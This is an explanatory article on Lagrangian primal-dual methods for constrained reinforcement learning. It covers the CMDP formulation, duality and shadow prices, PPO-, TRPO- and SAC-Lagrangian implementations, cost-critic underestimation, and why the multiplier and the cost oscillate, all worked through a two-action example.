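# Lagrangian primal-dual methods for constrained policy optimization

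## The constrained problem, its Lagrangian and a two-action example

Lagrangian primal-dual methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. They are used when the agent must also limit an unwanted quantity, called the cost. For example, a robot should walk fast without wearing out its joints, and a network controller should carry as much traffic as it can while keeping its users connected. The designer sets a limit on the average cost, and the algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward within that limit. It does this by subtracting a weighted penalty for cost from the reward and adjusting the weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, as the agent learns.

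The standard reference for the underlying problem is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The Lagrangian approach later became a common baseline in deep reinforcement learning. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes this to the approach's simplicity and effectiveness.

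### The problem

At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. Its policy π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. The environment answers with a new state, a reward R and a cost C, and one run from start to finish is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ (at most 1) that shrinks later rewards a little more with every step. Since the policy and the environment can both be random, returns differ between episodes, and the quantity to maximize is the expected return:

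J_R(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

The expected cost J_C(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. Write d for the cost limit. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, then poses the problem

maximize J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is feasible if it meets the limit, J_C ≤ d. Its violation is g = J_C − d, which is negative when the cost is below the limit. A task with several costs has one such inequality for each.

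The limit applies to the average cost. If d is 25 per episode, a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half is feasible. This is acceptable only in some applications.

An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that never randomizes, but under a constraint the best policy may have to randomize. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which scores 0 on both reward and a second measure, or move right, which scores 1 on reward and −1 on the second measure. An agent that starts on the right scores 1 on both. The average second score must not fall below zero. If 80% of episodes start on the left and only the first step counts, the best policy stays on the left with probability 0.75 and earns an average reward of 0.4. The best policy that doesn't randomize always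 stays and earns 0.2. The best probability of staying depends on how often episodes start on the left, so no single policy is best for every starting distribution, as one would be without the constraint.

### A limit or a weight

Many practitioners instead skip the constraint, choose a penalty weight w by hand and maximize J_R − wJ_C. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a navigation task of the kind that video-game developers face. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each constraint's weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

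With only the marker requirement, the agents met it at every weight, and many also navigated well. With the terrain requirement added, only 2 of 49 agents met both limits and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did. A finer grid might have included one, but it would have required more training runs.

A weight is an exchange rate between reward and cost that nobody knows in advance. The limit is in the units of the cost, such as collisions per episode or share of time on forbidden ground. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, that a weight means nothing on its own and rarely carries over to another task, because its effect depends on the scale and shape of the two quantities it trades off. In one of their examples, finding a weight that left half of a neural network's parameters at zero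 took seven complete training runs.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) supports this with experiments that trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight standard tasks. The weight at which the cost met the limit differed from task to task and, within a task, changed with the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon et al., 2019) says that tuning such weights can be "as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

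Choosing a limit also takes some knowledge. Roy and colleagues mention a research group that first had to train an agent without constraints to learn what range of costs was realistic. They instead use costs that equal 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise. The limit is then a frequency, so a designer can write "at most 1% of the time" without a trial run. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a plain penalty may be the better tool when the cost is only a soft preference. The case for a limit is strongest when the number comes from outside the training process, for example from a regulator or a battery's capacity.

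### The Lagrangian and its dual

The Lagrangian puts the objective and the constraint into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

When λ is fixed, the term λd does not depend on the policy, so maximizing L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the modified reward R − λC. This is why the method can be combined with almost any existing reinforcement learning algorithm.

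Suppose an opponent chooses λ to minimize L. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can push L to minus infinity by raising λ without bound. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to J_R. Maximizing over policies against this opponent is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

Primal-dual methods gain their leverage from reversing the order, so that λ comes first and the policy responds. The dual function is the best Lagrangian value that any policy can reach at a given multiplier:

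D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

Every value of D is an upper bound on the return achievable in the constrained problem. A feasible policy has J_C − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian value is at least its return, and D(λ) is at least as large as that Lagrangian value. The optimal multiplier λ* gives the lowest, and so the tightest, bound. Finding λ* is comparatively easy because D is convex, as a maximum of functions affine in λ, and the search covers only one number per constraint. But each evaluation of D requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

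The duality gap is the distance between the lowest value of D and the best feasible return. In general it can be positive, but for CMDPs Paternain and colleagues proved that it is zero under mild conditions. An optimal policy π* and multiplier λ* then form a saddle point:

L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ) for every policy π and every λ ≥ 0.

Neither side can do better by moving alone. A change of policy cannot raise L, and a change of multiplier cannot lower it.

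The main condition in that theorem is the Slater condition: some policy must satisfy the constraint with room to spare, J_C < d strictly. It also keeps the optimal multiplier from being arbitrarily large. Suppose a policy π₀ stays under the limit by a margin ξ. Its Lagrangian value at λ* is J_R(π₀) + λ*ξ, and this cannot exceed D(λ*), which equals the best feasible return when the gap is zero. Rearranging,

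λ* ≤ (best feasible return − J_R(π₀)) / ξ.

A wide margin at little loss of return means a modest multiplier. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the bound disappears.

The saddle point also satisfies complementary slackness, λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0, so either the optimal policy reaches the limit d or the multiplier λ* is zero. The penalty is unnecessary if the agent would stay under the limit without it.

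### The multiplier as a slope

The optimal multiplier also has a meaning as a number. Let J*(d) be the best return that any policy can achieve under the limit d, and suppose someone changes the limit to d′. Any policy that respects the new limit satisfies

J_R(π) = L(π, λ*) + λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ J*(d) + λ*(d′ − d),

because L(π, λ*) is at most D(λ*) = J*(d), and J_C(π) is at most d′. This holds for the best such policy as well, so J*(d′) ≤ J*(d) + λ*(d′ − d). Picture the best return as a curve over the limit. A straight line with slope λ* touches the curve at d and nowhere lies below it. Where the curve is smooth, that line is its tangent, and λ* is the slope of the best return as a function of the limit.

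Boyd and Vandenberghe derive the same two results for general constrained optimization in *Convex Optimization*. The inequality implies that tightening the limit by some amount reduces the optimal return by at least λ* times that amount, while loosening it raises the return by at most λ* times that amount. So if λ* is large, tightening the limit will reduce the return considerably, while loosening it may, but need not, produce a large gain.

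Economists call this slope a shadow price. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that reasons over knowledge graphs under computation budgets, and it interprets the system's multipliers as shadow prices. For example, the multiplier on the token budget is the accuracy that one more token would add.

Spoor and colleagues traced the curve by plotting return against cost for their fixed weights. On a task where a simulated robot circles inside a restricted area, the curve rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then flattens, so a limit of 10 lowers the return a lot and a limit of 100 hardly lowers it. For their hopping robot, the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Paternain and colleagues show that J* is concave over the set of all policies, which rules out this shape. For any two policies, a third can achieve any weighted average of their returns and costs,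 so the curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points. The second steep stretch probably reflects what the trained networks achieved rather than the best possible returns. Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing over noisy runs caused another irregularity on the same task.

### Gradient steps on the policy and the multiplier

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with parameters θ. A policy-gradient algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and uses them to estimate the gradient ∇J_R(θ), the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected return fastest. For every action in the batch it works out which change of θ would make that action likelier, and it weights that change by how much reward followed. Actions that preceded high returns become more frequent. The algorithm then moves θ a short way in the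 estimated direction, gathers new episodes and repeats. A gradient step on the Lagrangian differs only in that the cost has a gradient as well, and the algorithm subtracts it with weight λ:

θ ← θ + η_θ(∇J_R(θ) − λ∇J_C(θ)),

where the step size η_θ sets how far the parameters move.

The multiplier goes the other way, downhill on L. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a downhill step with step size η_λ, cut off at zero to keep the multiplier non-negative, is

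λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(J_C − d)).

This plain multiplier update needs only the average cost of recent episodes. If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 35 and η_λ is 0.01, the multiplier goes up by 0.1, and the next policy step puts more weight on avoiding cost. Once the cost drops below the limit, the multiplier comes down and the policy step puts more weight on reward again. With η_λ = 0 the multiplier never changes, and the method reduces to a cost penalty with a hand-set weight, as Ramirez and colleagues observe.

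In optimization theory, the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier λ is the dual variable, so an algorithm that alternates small updates of each is called "primal-dual". Dual descent is a related method that solves the policy problem almost completely before each change of λ. Roy and colleagues trace the idea of ascending in one variable while descending in the other to 1958 work by Uzawa and co-authors.

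### The two-action example

A problem with one state and two actions is enough to show all of these quantities. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar problem to compare algorithms. In the example here, action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, each episode lasts one step, and the cost limit is d = 0.4. A policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing A. Then J_R = p and J_C = p, so the best feasible policy is p = 0.4, with a return of 0.4.

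The Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.4) = p(1 − λ) + 0.4λ.

For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is linear in p with slope 1 − λ, so its maximum is at p = 1 when λ < 1 and at p = 0 when λ > 1. The dual function is therefore 1 − 0.6λ for λ ≤ 1 and 0.4λ for λ ≥ 1.

| λ | p that maximizes L | Cost of that policy | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | every p from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
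| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

D reaches its minimum of 0.4 at λ* = 1. That minimum equals the best feasible return, so the duality gap is zero. The multiplier also equals the slope of the best return as a function of the limit, since J*(d) = d for limits between 0 and 1. If the limit were 1.5, the agent could choose A every time without reaching it, and complementary slackness would make the multiplier 0.

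Always choosing B satisfies the Slater condition with a margin of 0.4 and a return of 0, so the bound on the multiplier is (0.4 − 0)/0.4 = 1, which equals the true value. With a limit of d = 0, the condition fails because no policy has a cost below zero, and every λ ≥ 1 minimizes the dual function. The plain update can then never lower the multiplier, because the violation p − 0 is never negative.

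At λ = 1 the Lagrangian equals 0.4 for every p, so every policy maximizes it, including the one that always chooses A and exceeds the limit by 0.6. The optimal multiplier alone therefore does not determine the optimal policy. Ramirez and colleagues construct a more difficult case, minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x under a limit between 0 and 1. A penalty weight below 1 gives the solution that ignores the limit, a weight above 1 gives sin x = 0, and at exactly 1 these two solutions tie. The constrained solution lies strictly between them and does not minimize the penalized objective at any weight. In the two-action problem, p = 0.4 is among the maximizers at λ = 1 because the policy can randomize.

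If a primal-dual method adjusts p directly, the gradient of L with respect to p is 1 − λ, and each update changes the multiplier λ by η_λ(p − 0.4), without letting it fall below zero. With η_λ = 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.06 per update at p = 1 and falls by 0.04 at p = 0. Both p and λ stop changing only at the solution, p = 0.4 and λ = 1. In real training runs, however, Stooke and colleagues saw the cost and the multiplier oscillate instead of settling.

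## How a deep actor-critic Lagrangian algorithm works

The policy step needs the gradients of expected return and expected cost, and the multiplier step needs the expected cost itself. Actor-critic algorithms estimate the gradients with two kinds of neural network. The actor is the policy. A critic predicts the total reward or cost that will follow from a state, and the algorithm uses this prediction as a baseline to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than usual.

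According to Spoor and colleagues, Lagrangian methods in practice most often build on proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm that restrains how much the policy changes in one iteration. Ray, Achiam and Amodei combined it with a learned multiplier in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and called the result PPO-Lagrangian. The paper also introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards.

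### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

The algorithm first runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps. Spoor and colleagues used 20,000, which makes 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. The algorithm then estimates J_C by averaging the total cost of each episode. This estimate is noisy. For example, if episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 20 episodes has a standard error of about 4.5.

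The algorithm then applies the plain multiplier update to this estimate. The *Lagrangian Methods* page of OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, lists a code structure in which this update comes before the policy step, so the new penalty takes effect immediately. The page's explanatory text puts the update after the policy step, but the order makes little difference if λ changes slowly.

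PPO-Lagrangian has two critics. V_R(s) predicts the discounted reward still to come from state s under the current policy, and V_C(s) predicts the discounted cost. After an action with cost C that leads from s to s′, the quantity

δ = C + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s)

is positive if the step turned out costlier than the critic's prediction. The cost advantage A_C adds up the δ of this step and of the later ones, with weights that usually shrink by a factor of 0.95γ per step. The reward advantage A_R is the same sum for rewards. The critics learn by regression on the rewards and costs that followed each state. OmniSafe fits them after the policy step, while Stooke and colleagues fit them before it.

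The algorithm merges the two advantages into one number per action:

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).

An action with A_R = 2 and A_C = 1.5 has a merged advantage of 0.83 at λ = 0.5, so the policy step makes the action more likely. At λ = 3 the merged advantage is −0.63, so the policy step makes the action less likely. The sign changes at λ = 4/3, which is the action's extra reward per unit of extra cost.

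Now PPO changes the policy's parameters. For every stored action it computes the ratio q between the action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and it maximizes the average over the batch of

min(qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" cuts q off at the two bounds and ε is usually 0.2. An action with a positive advantage adds nothing more to this objective once it is 20% likelier than before, and an action with a negative advantage adds nothing more once it is 20% less likely. PPO can therefore go over the same batch several times without moving far from the policy that gathered it. Spoor and colleagues allowed up to 20 rounds of updates per batch. Stooke and colleagues clip the reward and cost terms separately, before they combine them.

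TRPO-Lagrangian, the other algorithm Ray and colleagues built, differs only in the last step. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) explicitly limits the distance between the old and new policies instead of using clipping.

### The division by 1 + λ

With u = λ/(1 + λ), the merged advantage is (1 − u)A_R − uA_C, a weighted average of the reward advantage and the negative cost advantage. Without dividing by 1 + λ, the cost part of the gradient would be 20 times as large at λ = 20 as at λ = 1. Stooke and colleagues warn that a large multiplier can then make single parameter updates large enough to destabilize learning. In their experiments, they applied the division to both their own method and the ordinary Lagrangian baseline.

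The division does not change the direction of the gradient, so the algorithm still optimizes toward the same policy at a given λ. It does slow reward learning while λ is high. At λ = 20, the reward has a weight of 1/21, compared with 1 without the division. For TRPO-Lagrangian, the division should hardly matter, because the limit on policy change already fixes the step length and multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not move its maximum.

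### Separate critics, or one for the penalized reward

The policy maximizes R − λC, but a single critic trained on that combined signal has to predict V_R(s) − λV_C(s), which changes whenever λ does. Consider a state with V_R = 10 and V_C = 20. At λ = 0.5 the combined value is 0. If λ rises to 1, the correct value drops to −10 at once, while the critic's output stays near 0 and distorts the advantages until the critic has trained on enough new data. Separate critics for V_R and V_C avoid this problem. Both values depend only on the policy, so a change in λ affects how the algorithm weights the two predictions but not how accurate they are. Stooke and colleagues chose separate critics for this reason, since their multiplier can change fast.

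*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses a single critic. Its algorithm, RCPO, replaces the reward with r − λc and trains an ordinary actor and critic on it. RCPO still updates the multiplier λ using the measured value of the original constraint. Using a single critic removes the need for a second critic network and requires almost no change to the reinforcement learning code.

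RCPO also handles constraints that a critic cannot learn directly. A critic learns from a recursion in which a state's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Some constraints, such as a limit on a robot's average torque over an episode, may not follow this recursion. RCPO therefore guides the policy with the discounted sum of the penalty, which does follow it, and keeps raising the multiplier until the real constraint holds. For this to work, reducing the discounted sum must also reduce the constrained quantity enough to meet its limit. In the torque example, applying no torque minimizes both quantities, and the convergence proof by Tessler and colleagues assumes this kind of agreement.

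"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tests the benefit of a critic on a small grid world, where a rover must cross a field of rocks while keeping its probability of crashing below a limit. With limits of both 1% and 50%, RCPO learned faster and with less variance than a Lagrangian method that estimated everything from complete episodes.

In the simulated robot experiments, the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the multiplier and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the policy. A single critic can track a multiplier that changes this slowly, but it becomes a disadvantage when the multiplier has to respond within a few iterations.

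### SAC-Lagrangian and the cost critic

PPO discards each batch after use because its gradient estimate is valid only near the policy that gathered the data. Off-policy algorithms keep old transitions in a replay memory and train on them many times, so they need far fewer steps in the environment. This matters if every unsafe step does damage. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for staying random, and SAC-Lagrangian is its constrained version.

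Its critics take both the state and the action as inputs. Q_C(s, a) predicts the discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. To train it, the algorithm draws stored transitions and moves Q_C(s, a) towards the target c + γQ_C(s′, a′), where a′ is an action the current policy would choose in the next state s′. The actor then learns to choose actions with a high Q_R − λQ_C.

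The multiplier update changes as well. Most of the stored episodes come from older policies, so their costs do not measure the current one. The off-policy method that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, built for autonomous driving therefore takes the cost from the critic:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(average of Q_C(s, π(s)) − d)),

with the average over replayed states s. These states come from all parts of an episode, so the average is the discounted cost to come from a typical stored state, which can differ from the J_C of a whole episode.

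Errors in the cost critic now directly affect the multiplier. If the true cost is 27, the limit is 25 and the critic's estimate is 23, the multiplier falls when it should rise. The multiplier stops changing when the *estimated* cost equals the limit, so if the critic is always 4 too low, training settles at a true cost of 29. The same constant error in the reward critic would be harmless because, as Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reward estimates only have to rank the actions correctly, while the algorithm compares cost estimates with an absolute threshold.

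PPO-Lagrangian is less vulnerable to a poor cost critic. The critic's errors still distort the policy step, but the multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit.

### Why the critic underestimates cost

Cost estimates for the actions a policy chooses tend to be too low, even if the critic's errors average out to zero, because favouring actions with low estimates means favouring actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic independently estimates each as 8 or 12 with equal probability. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 in three cases out of four, so the average estimate for the chosen action is 9.

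The training targets then spread the error, because the estimate for s includes the estimate for s′, which includes the estimate for the state after it. If every step adds an error of −0.1 and γ is 0.99, the total error approaches −10. Replayed data make the error worse, since the replay memory may hold few examples of the actions that the current policy prefers, and the critic's errors are larger for actions with few examples.

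Wu and colleagues measured the error in the critic's cost estimates in SAC-Lagrangian. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did poorly at keeping to the limit.

Their correction trains several cost critics on the same data from different initial weights, and replaces the single estimate by

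mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation.

The critics' estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the corrected estimate rises most for unfamiliar actions. If four critics give 20, 22, 26 and 28, their mean is 24 and their standard deviation is about 3.2. With k = 0.5, the corrected estimate is 25.6, so under a limit of 25 the multiplier goes up even though the mean is below the limit. Wu and colleagues used four critics for simulated robots with a speed limit and six for Safety Gym, with k = 0.5 on every task but one.

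A cautious estimate also rules out some feasible policies. To recover these policies, the full algorithm, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), adds a quadratic penalty that stabilizes training near a solution. The stored data then concentrate around the current policy, the critics' estimates move closer together, and the safety margin shrinks without any change to k.

CAL earned more reward from limited data than three other off-policy methods, including SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier. It matched the reward of on-policy methods trained on 5 million steps, with much less data and fewer violations. Ablations suggest that the correction is necessary. With k = 0, violations increased markedly, and on two Safety Gym tasks the final policy did not meet the limit. Too large a k reduced reward. CAL also usually makes 20 updates per environment step, many more than the other methods did.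 Its lead does not seem to come only from these extra updates, because when Wu and colleagues gave the other methods as many on two tasks, their rewards improved but their constraint violations did not.

They also ran CAL on a commercial advertising platform, where it set bids for advertisers who each required a minimum return on their spending. The policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the best competing method, but it still missed the required return in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other methods.

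The corrected estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, because critics trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. On a button-pressing task where costs were rare, it failed to overestimate the cost early in training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still lists underestimated costs as a reason off-policy Lagrangian methods often exceed their cost limits. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes most violations during training to underestimated costs, including in methods without a multiplier. It adds a further cost, based on a memory of high-cost regions, to steer the policy away before it returns to them.

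### Choices that implementations make

The usual way to keep λ non-negative is projection, which sets λ to zero whenever the plain update would make it negative. The multiplier class in OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* uses projection. The alternative is to train an unrestricted number x and set λ = log(1 + eˣ), the softplus function. Zhang and colleagues use softplus for a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. With softplus, λ never reaches exactly zero and changes slowly near it. A plain gradient step on x changes λ by η_λ(J_C − d)(1 − e^(−λ))², so at λ = 0.01 the multiplier moves about ten thousand times more slowly than under projection.

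Some implementations cap the multiplier λ so that it can't grow forever when no policy can meet the limit. OmniSafe's class accepts an upper bound on λ but sets none by default. Its PID version has a maximum penalty, which Spoor and colleagues set to 100. RCPO projects λ onto a range from 0 to some λ_max. If the cap is below the optimal multiplier, λ gets stuck at the cap and the method becomes a fixed penalty that is too weak.

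Ray and colleagues limit the undiscounted cost of an episode, and Stooke and colleagues also use undiscounted costs to update the multiplier. The critics, however, usually discount costs by a factor of 0.99 per step. A cost 500 steps ahead then counts in full for the multiplier but for less than 1% of its value in the cost advantage, so the policy may get little guidance about how to avoid costs far in the future. Discounting also changes the size of the limit. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, and its discounted sum is 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5. A limit of 25 taken from PPO-Lagrangian is therefore ten times looser in an algorithm that updates the multiplier with a critic's discounted cost estimates.

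An algorithm's name does not always indicate which update rule it uses. For example, the PPO-Lagrangian agent in the FSRL library uses the PID update rather than the plain one.

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another library, gives a cost limit of 25, an initial multiplier of 0.001 and a multiplier learning rate of 0.035. For PPO it lists a clipping range of 0.2, a discount of 0.99, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for both actor and critics. OmniSafe keeps most of its numbers in preset configuration files. Its documentation specifies actor and critic networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and it has separate discount settings for reward and cost. Published settings for the multiplier vary widely:

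| | Initial λ | Learning rate of λ | Cost limit | Cost that drives λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 0.001 | 0.035 | 25 | measured, per episode |
| Spoor and colleagues, using OmniSafe | 1 | 0.035 | 10 to 400, by task | measured, per episode |
| Tessler and colleagues, robots | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 25% average torque | measured, per episode |
| Zhang and colleagues, off-policy | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | critic's estimate |

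The learning rates are not directly comparable because the costs have different units and the optimizers may differ. OmniSafe warns that a high initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, while low values can lead to constraint violations.

### One update by hand

SafePO's documentation includes an example in which the average episode cost is 50 and the limit is 25. With the plain rule, the multiplier would become

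0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876.

SafePO, however, updates the multiplier with Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Here the gradient is the violation, 25. With Adam's usual settings, the first update gives m = 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 and v = 0.001 × 25² = 0.625. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam divides them by 0.1 and 0.001, which gives 25 and 625. The step is the learning rate times the first number over the square root of the second:

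0.035 × 25/√625 = 0.035.

The new multiplier is 0.036. The size of the violation cancels out, so an episode cost of 26 or 500 would have led to the same first step. Cost has a weight of 0.036/1.036, or about 3%, in the merged advantage, compared with 47% under the plain rule. If the cost stayed at 50, Adam would need 25 updates to raise the multiplier to 0.876, or half a million environment steps at 20,000 steps per iteration.

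Adam's step also depends on earlier batches. Suppose the next batch has an average cost of 20, 5 below the limit. The plain rule would lower the multiplier by 0.175. In Adam, m becomes 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.75 and v becomes about 0.649, or 9.2 and 325 after correction. The step is 0.035 × 9.2/√325, about +0.018, so the multiplier rises to 0.054 even though the cost is under the limit.

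## Why the multiplier and the cost oscillate

Adam's running averages can push the multiplier the wrong way for a few updates, but the plain update can oscillate even with exact gradients. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls oscillation near the cost limit common in primal-dual methods. Platt and Barr explained the oscillation before deep reinforcement learning, in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988). They studied neural networks that had to satisfy constraints and found that such a system moves like a mass on a spring.

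### The policy as a mass on a spring

Suppose the steps are so small that training is practically continuous. Choose the unit of time so that the policy parameters move at a rate equal to their gradient, and let α = η_λ/η_θ be the relative speed of the multiplier. As long as λ stays above zero,

θ′ = ∇J_R(θ) − λ∇J_C(θ)

λ′ = αg(θ)

where a prime marks a rate of change and g = J_C − d is the violation. Differentiating the first equation once more gives

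θ″ = ∇²J_R θ′ − λ∇²J_C θ′ − λ′∇J_C.

Here ∇²J_R is the Hessian of the return, the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures how the return curves as the parameters change. Now replace λ′ by αg and move everything to one side:

θ″ + Aθ′ + αg∇J_C = 0, with A = λ∇²J_C − ∇²J_R.

Platt and Barr minimize an objective f instead of maximizing a return, so their A is the Hessian of f plus λ times the Hessian of the constraint. The two forms are the same when f = −J_R.

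The last term on the left acts as a spring, pulling the policy back towards the limit with a force that grows with the violation. The middle term, which contains the damping matrix A, acts as friction. Without friction, the policy reaches the limit at full speed and overshoots it.

To find out when the motion dies down, Platt and Barr borrow the idea of energy from physics. With the relative speed α included, the total energy is

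E = ½|θ′|² + ½αg²,

and the equation of motion implies that E changes at the rate −θ′ᵀAθ′. If A is positive definite, θ′ᵀAθ′ is positive for every direction of movement, so the system loses energy whenever the policy moves. Provided the parameters and the multiplier stay bounded, the policy comes to rest with the constraint satisfied. This covers quadratic programming, where a quadratic objective supplies the friction and linear constraints take none of it away. On a decoding task with a linear objective, however, Platt and Barr got undamped oscillations, which they stopped by adding a quadratic penalty.

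### Why a neural policy may have no damping

The damping matrix A is minus the Hessian of the Lagrangian with respect to the policy parameters, so damping is positive where the Lagrangian curves downward in every direction. Neither J_R nor J_C has a dependable curvature as a function of a neural network's weights, so *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) analyses the training problem as non-convex in the policy. Where the Lagrangian curves upward along the policy's path, the damping is negative and the oscillation gains energy.

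If the optimal policy maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, the damping at the solution cannot be negative, but it can be zero. It is zero in the important case where the optimal policy has to randomize between two policies that tie at λ*. The Lagrangian is then flat between those two policies, so it has no curvature in the direction that changes the cost.

The two-action example is such a case. Its Lagrangian is linear in p, so the second derivative is zero everywhere. Take α = 0.04. Away from the bounds on p and λ, the equations are

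p′ = 1 − λ and λ′ = 0.04(p − 0.4),

which combine into p″ = −0.04(p − 0.4). This is a spring with no friction term. Starting from p = 0.6 and λ = 1, the solution is

p = 0.4 + 0.2 cos(0.2t) and λ = 1 + 0.04 sin(0.2t).

| Time | p, which is also the cost | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 7.9 | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| 15.7 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 23.6 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| 31.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 |

The cycle takes 2π/0.2, or about 31 time units, and repeats forever. At time 7.9 the cost equals its limit, but the multiplier is at its highest, so p keeps falling. At time 15.7 the multiplier has the correct value of 1, but the policy is as far from the solution as it ever gets.

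A little curvature in the return would make the oscillation die out. If the return were p − 0.05(p − 0.4)² instead of p, the solution would be the same, but the equation would gain a friction term of 0.1p′ and the oscillation would halve every 14 time units.

A network usually doesn't adjust p directly. If it outputs a number θ and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the damping becomes (λ − 1)p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). For p below 0.5, this has the same sign as λ − 1. The gains and losses of energy cancel over each full cycle, so the policy still circles the solution without approaching it.

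### Finite steps and the order of the updates

Real algorithms take steps of finite size, and then it matters whether the multiplier update uses the old policy or the new one. Let both step sizes be 0.1 in the two-action example, and write u = p − 0.4 and v = λ − 1 for the distances from the solution. If both updates use the old values, then

u ← u − 0.1v and v ← v + 0.1u,

and multiplying out shows that u² + v² grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step. The amplitude grows by √1.01, about 0.5%, and doubles in about 139 steps. A run that starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 1 reaches p = 0 after about 280 steps. The bound then stops the spiral from growing, and p goes on swinging between 0 and roughly 0.87.

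If the multiplier update uses the new p, the quantity u² + v² − 0.1uv stays constant. The pair (p, λ) therefore moves around a nearly circular ellipse, completing a lap every 63 steps, and the amplitude of the oscillation doesn't change.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues proved both results for the same equations in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), while studying image generators that consist of two networks trained against each other. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) covers the version with many variables on each side. In that version, simultaneous updates diverge at any step size, while alternating updates stay bounded if the steps are small enough.

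Constrained reinforcement learning methods use both alternating and simultaneous updates. Stooke and colleagues alternate them by measuring the current policy's cost, updating the multiplier, and then training the policy with the new multiplier. Belouadah and colleagues use simultaneous updates, since they train the policy with the old multiplier and then update the multiplier with the old policy's cost. However, their method also has a penalty term that adds damping.

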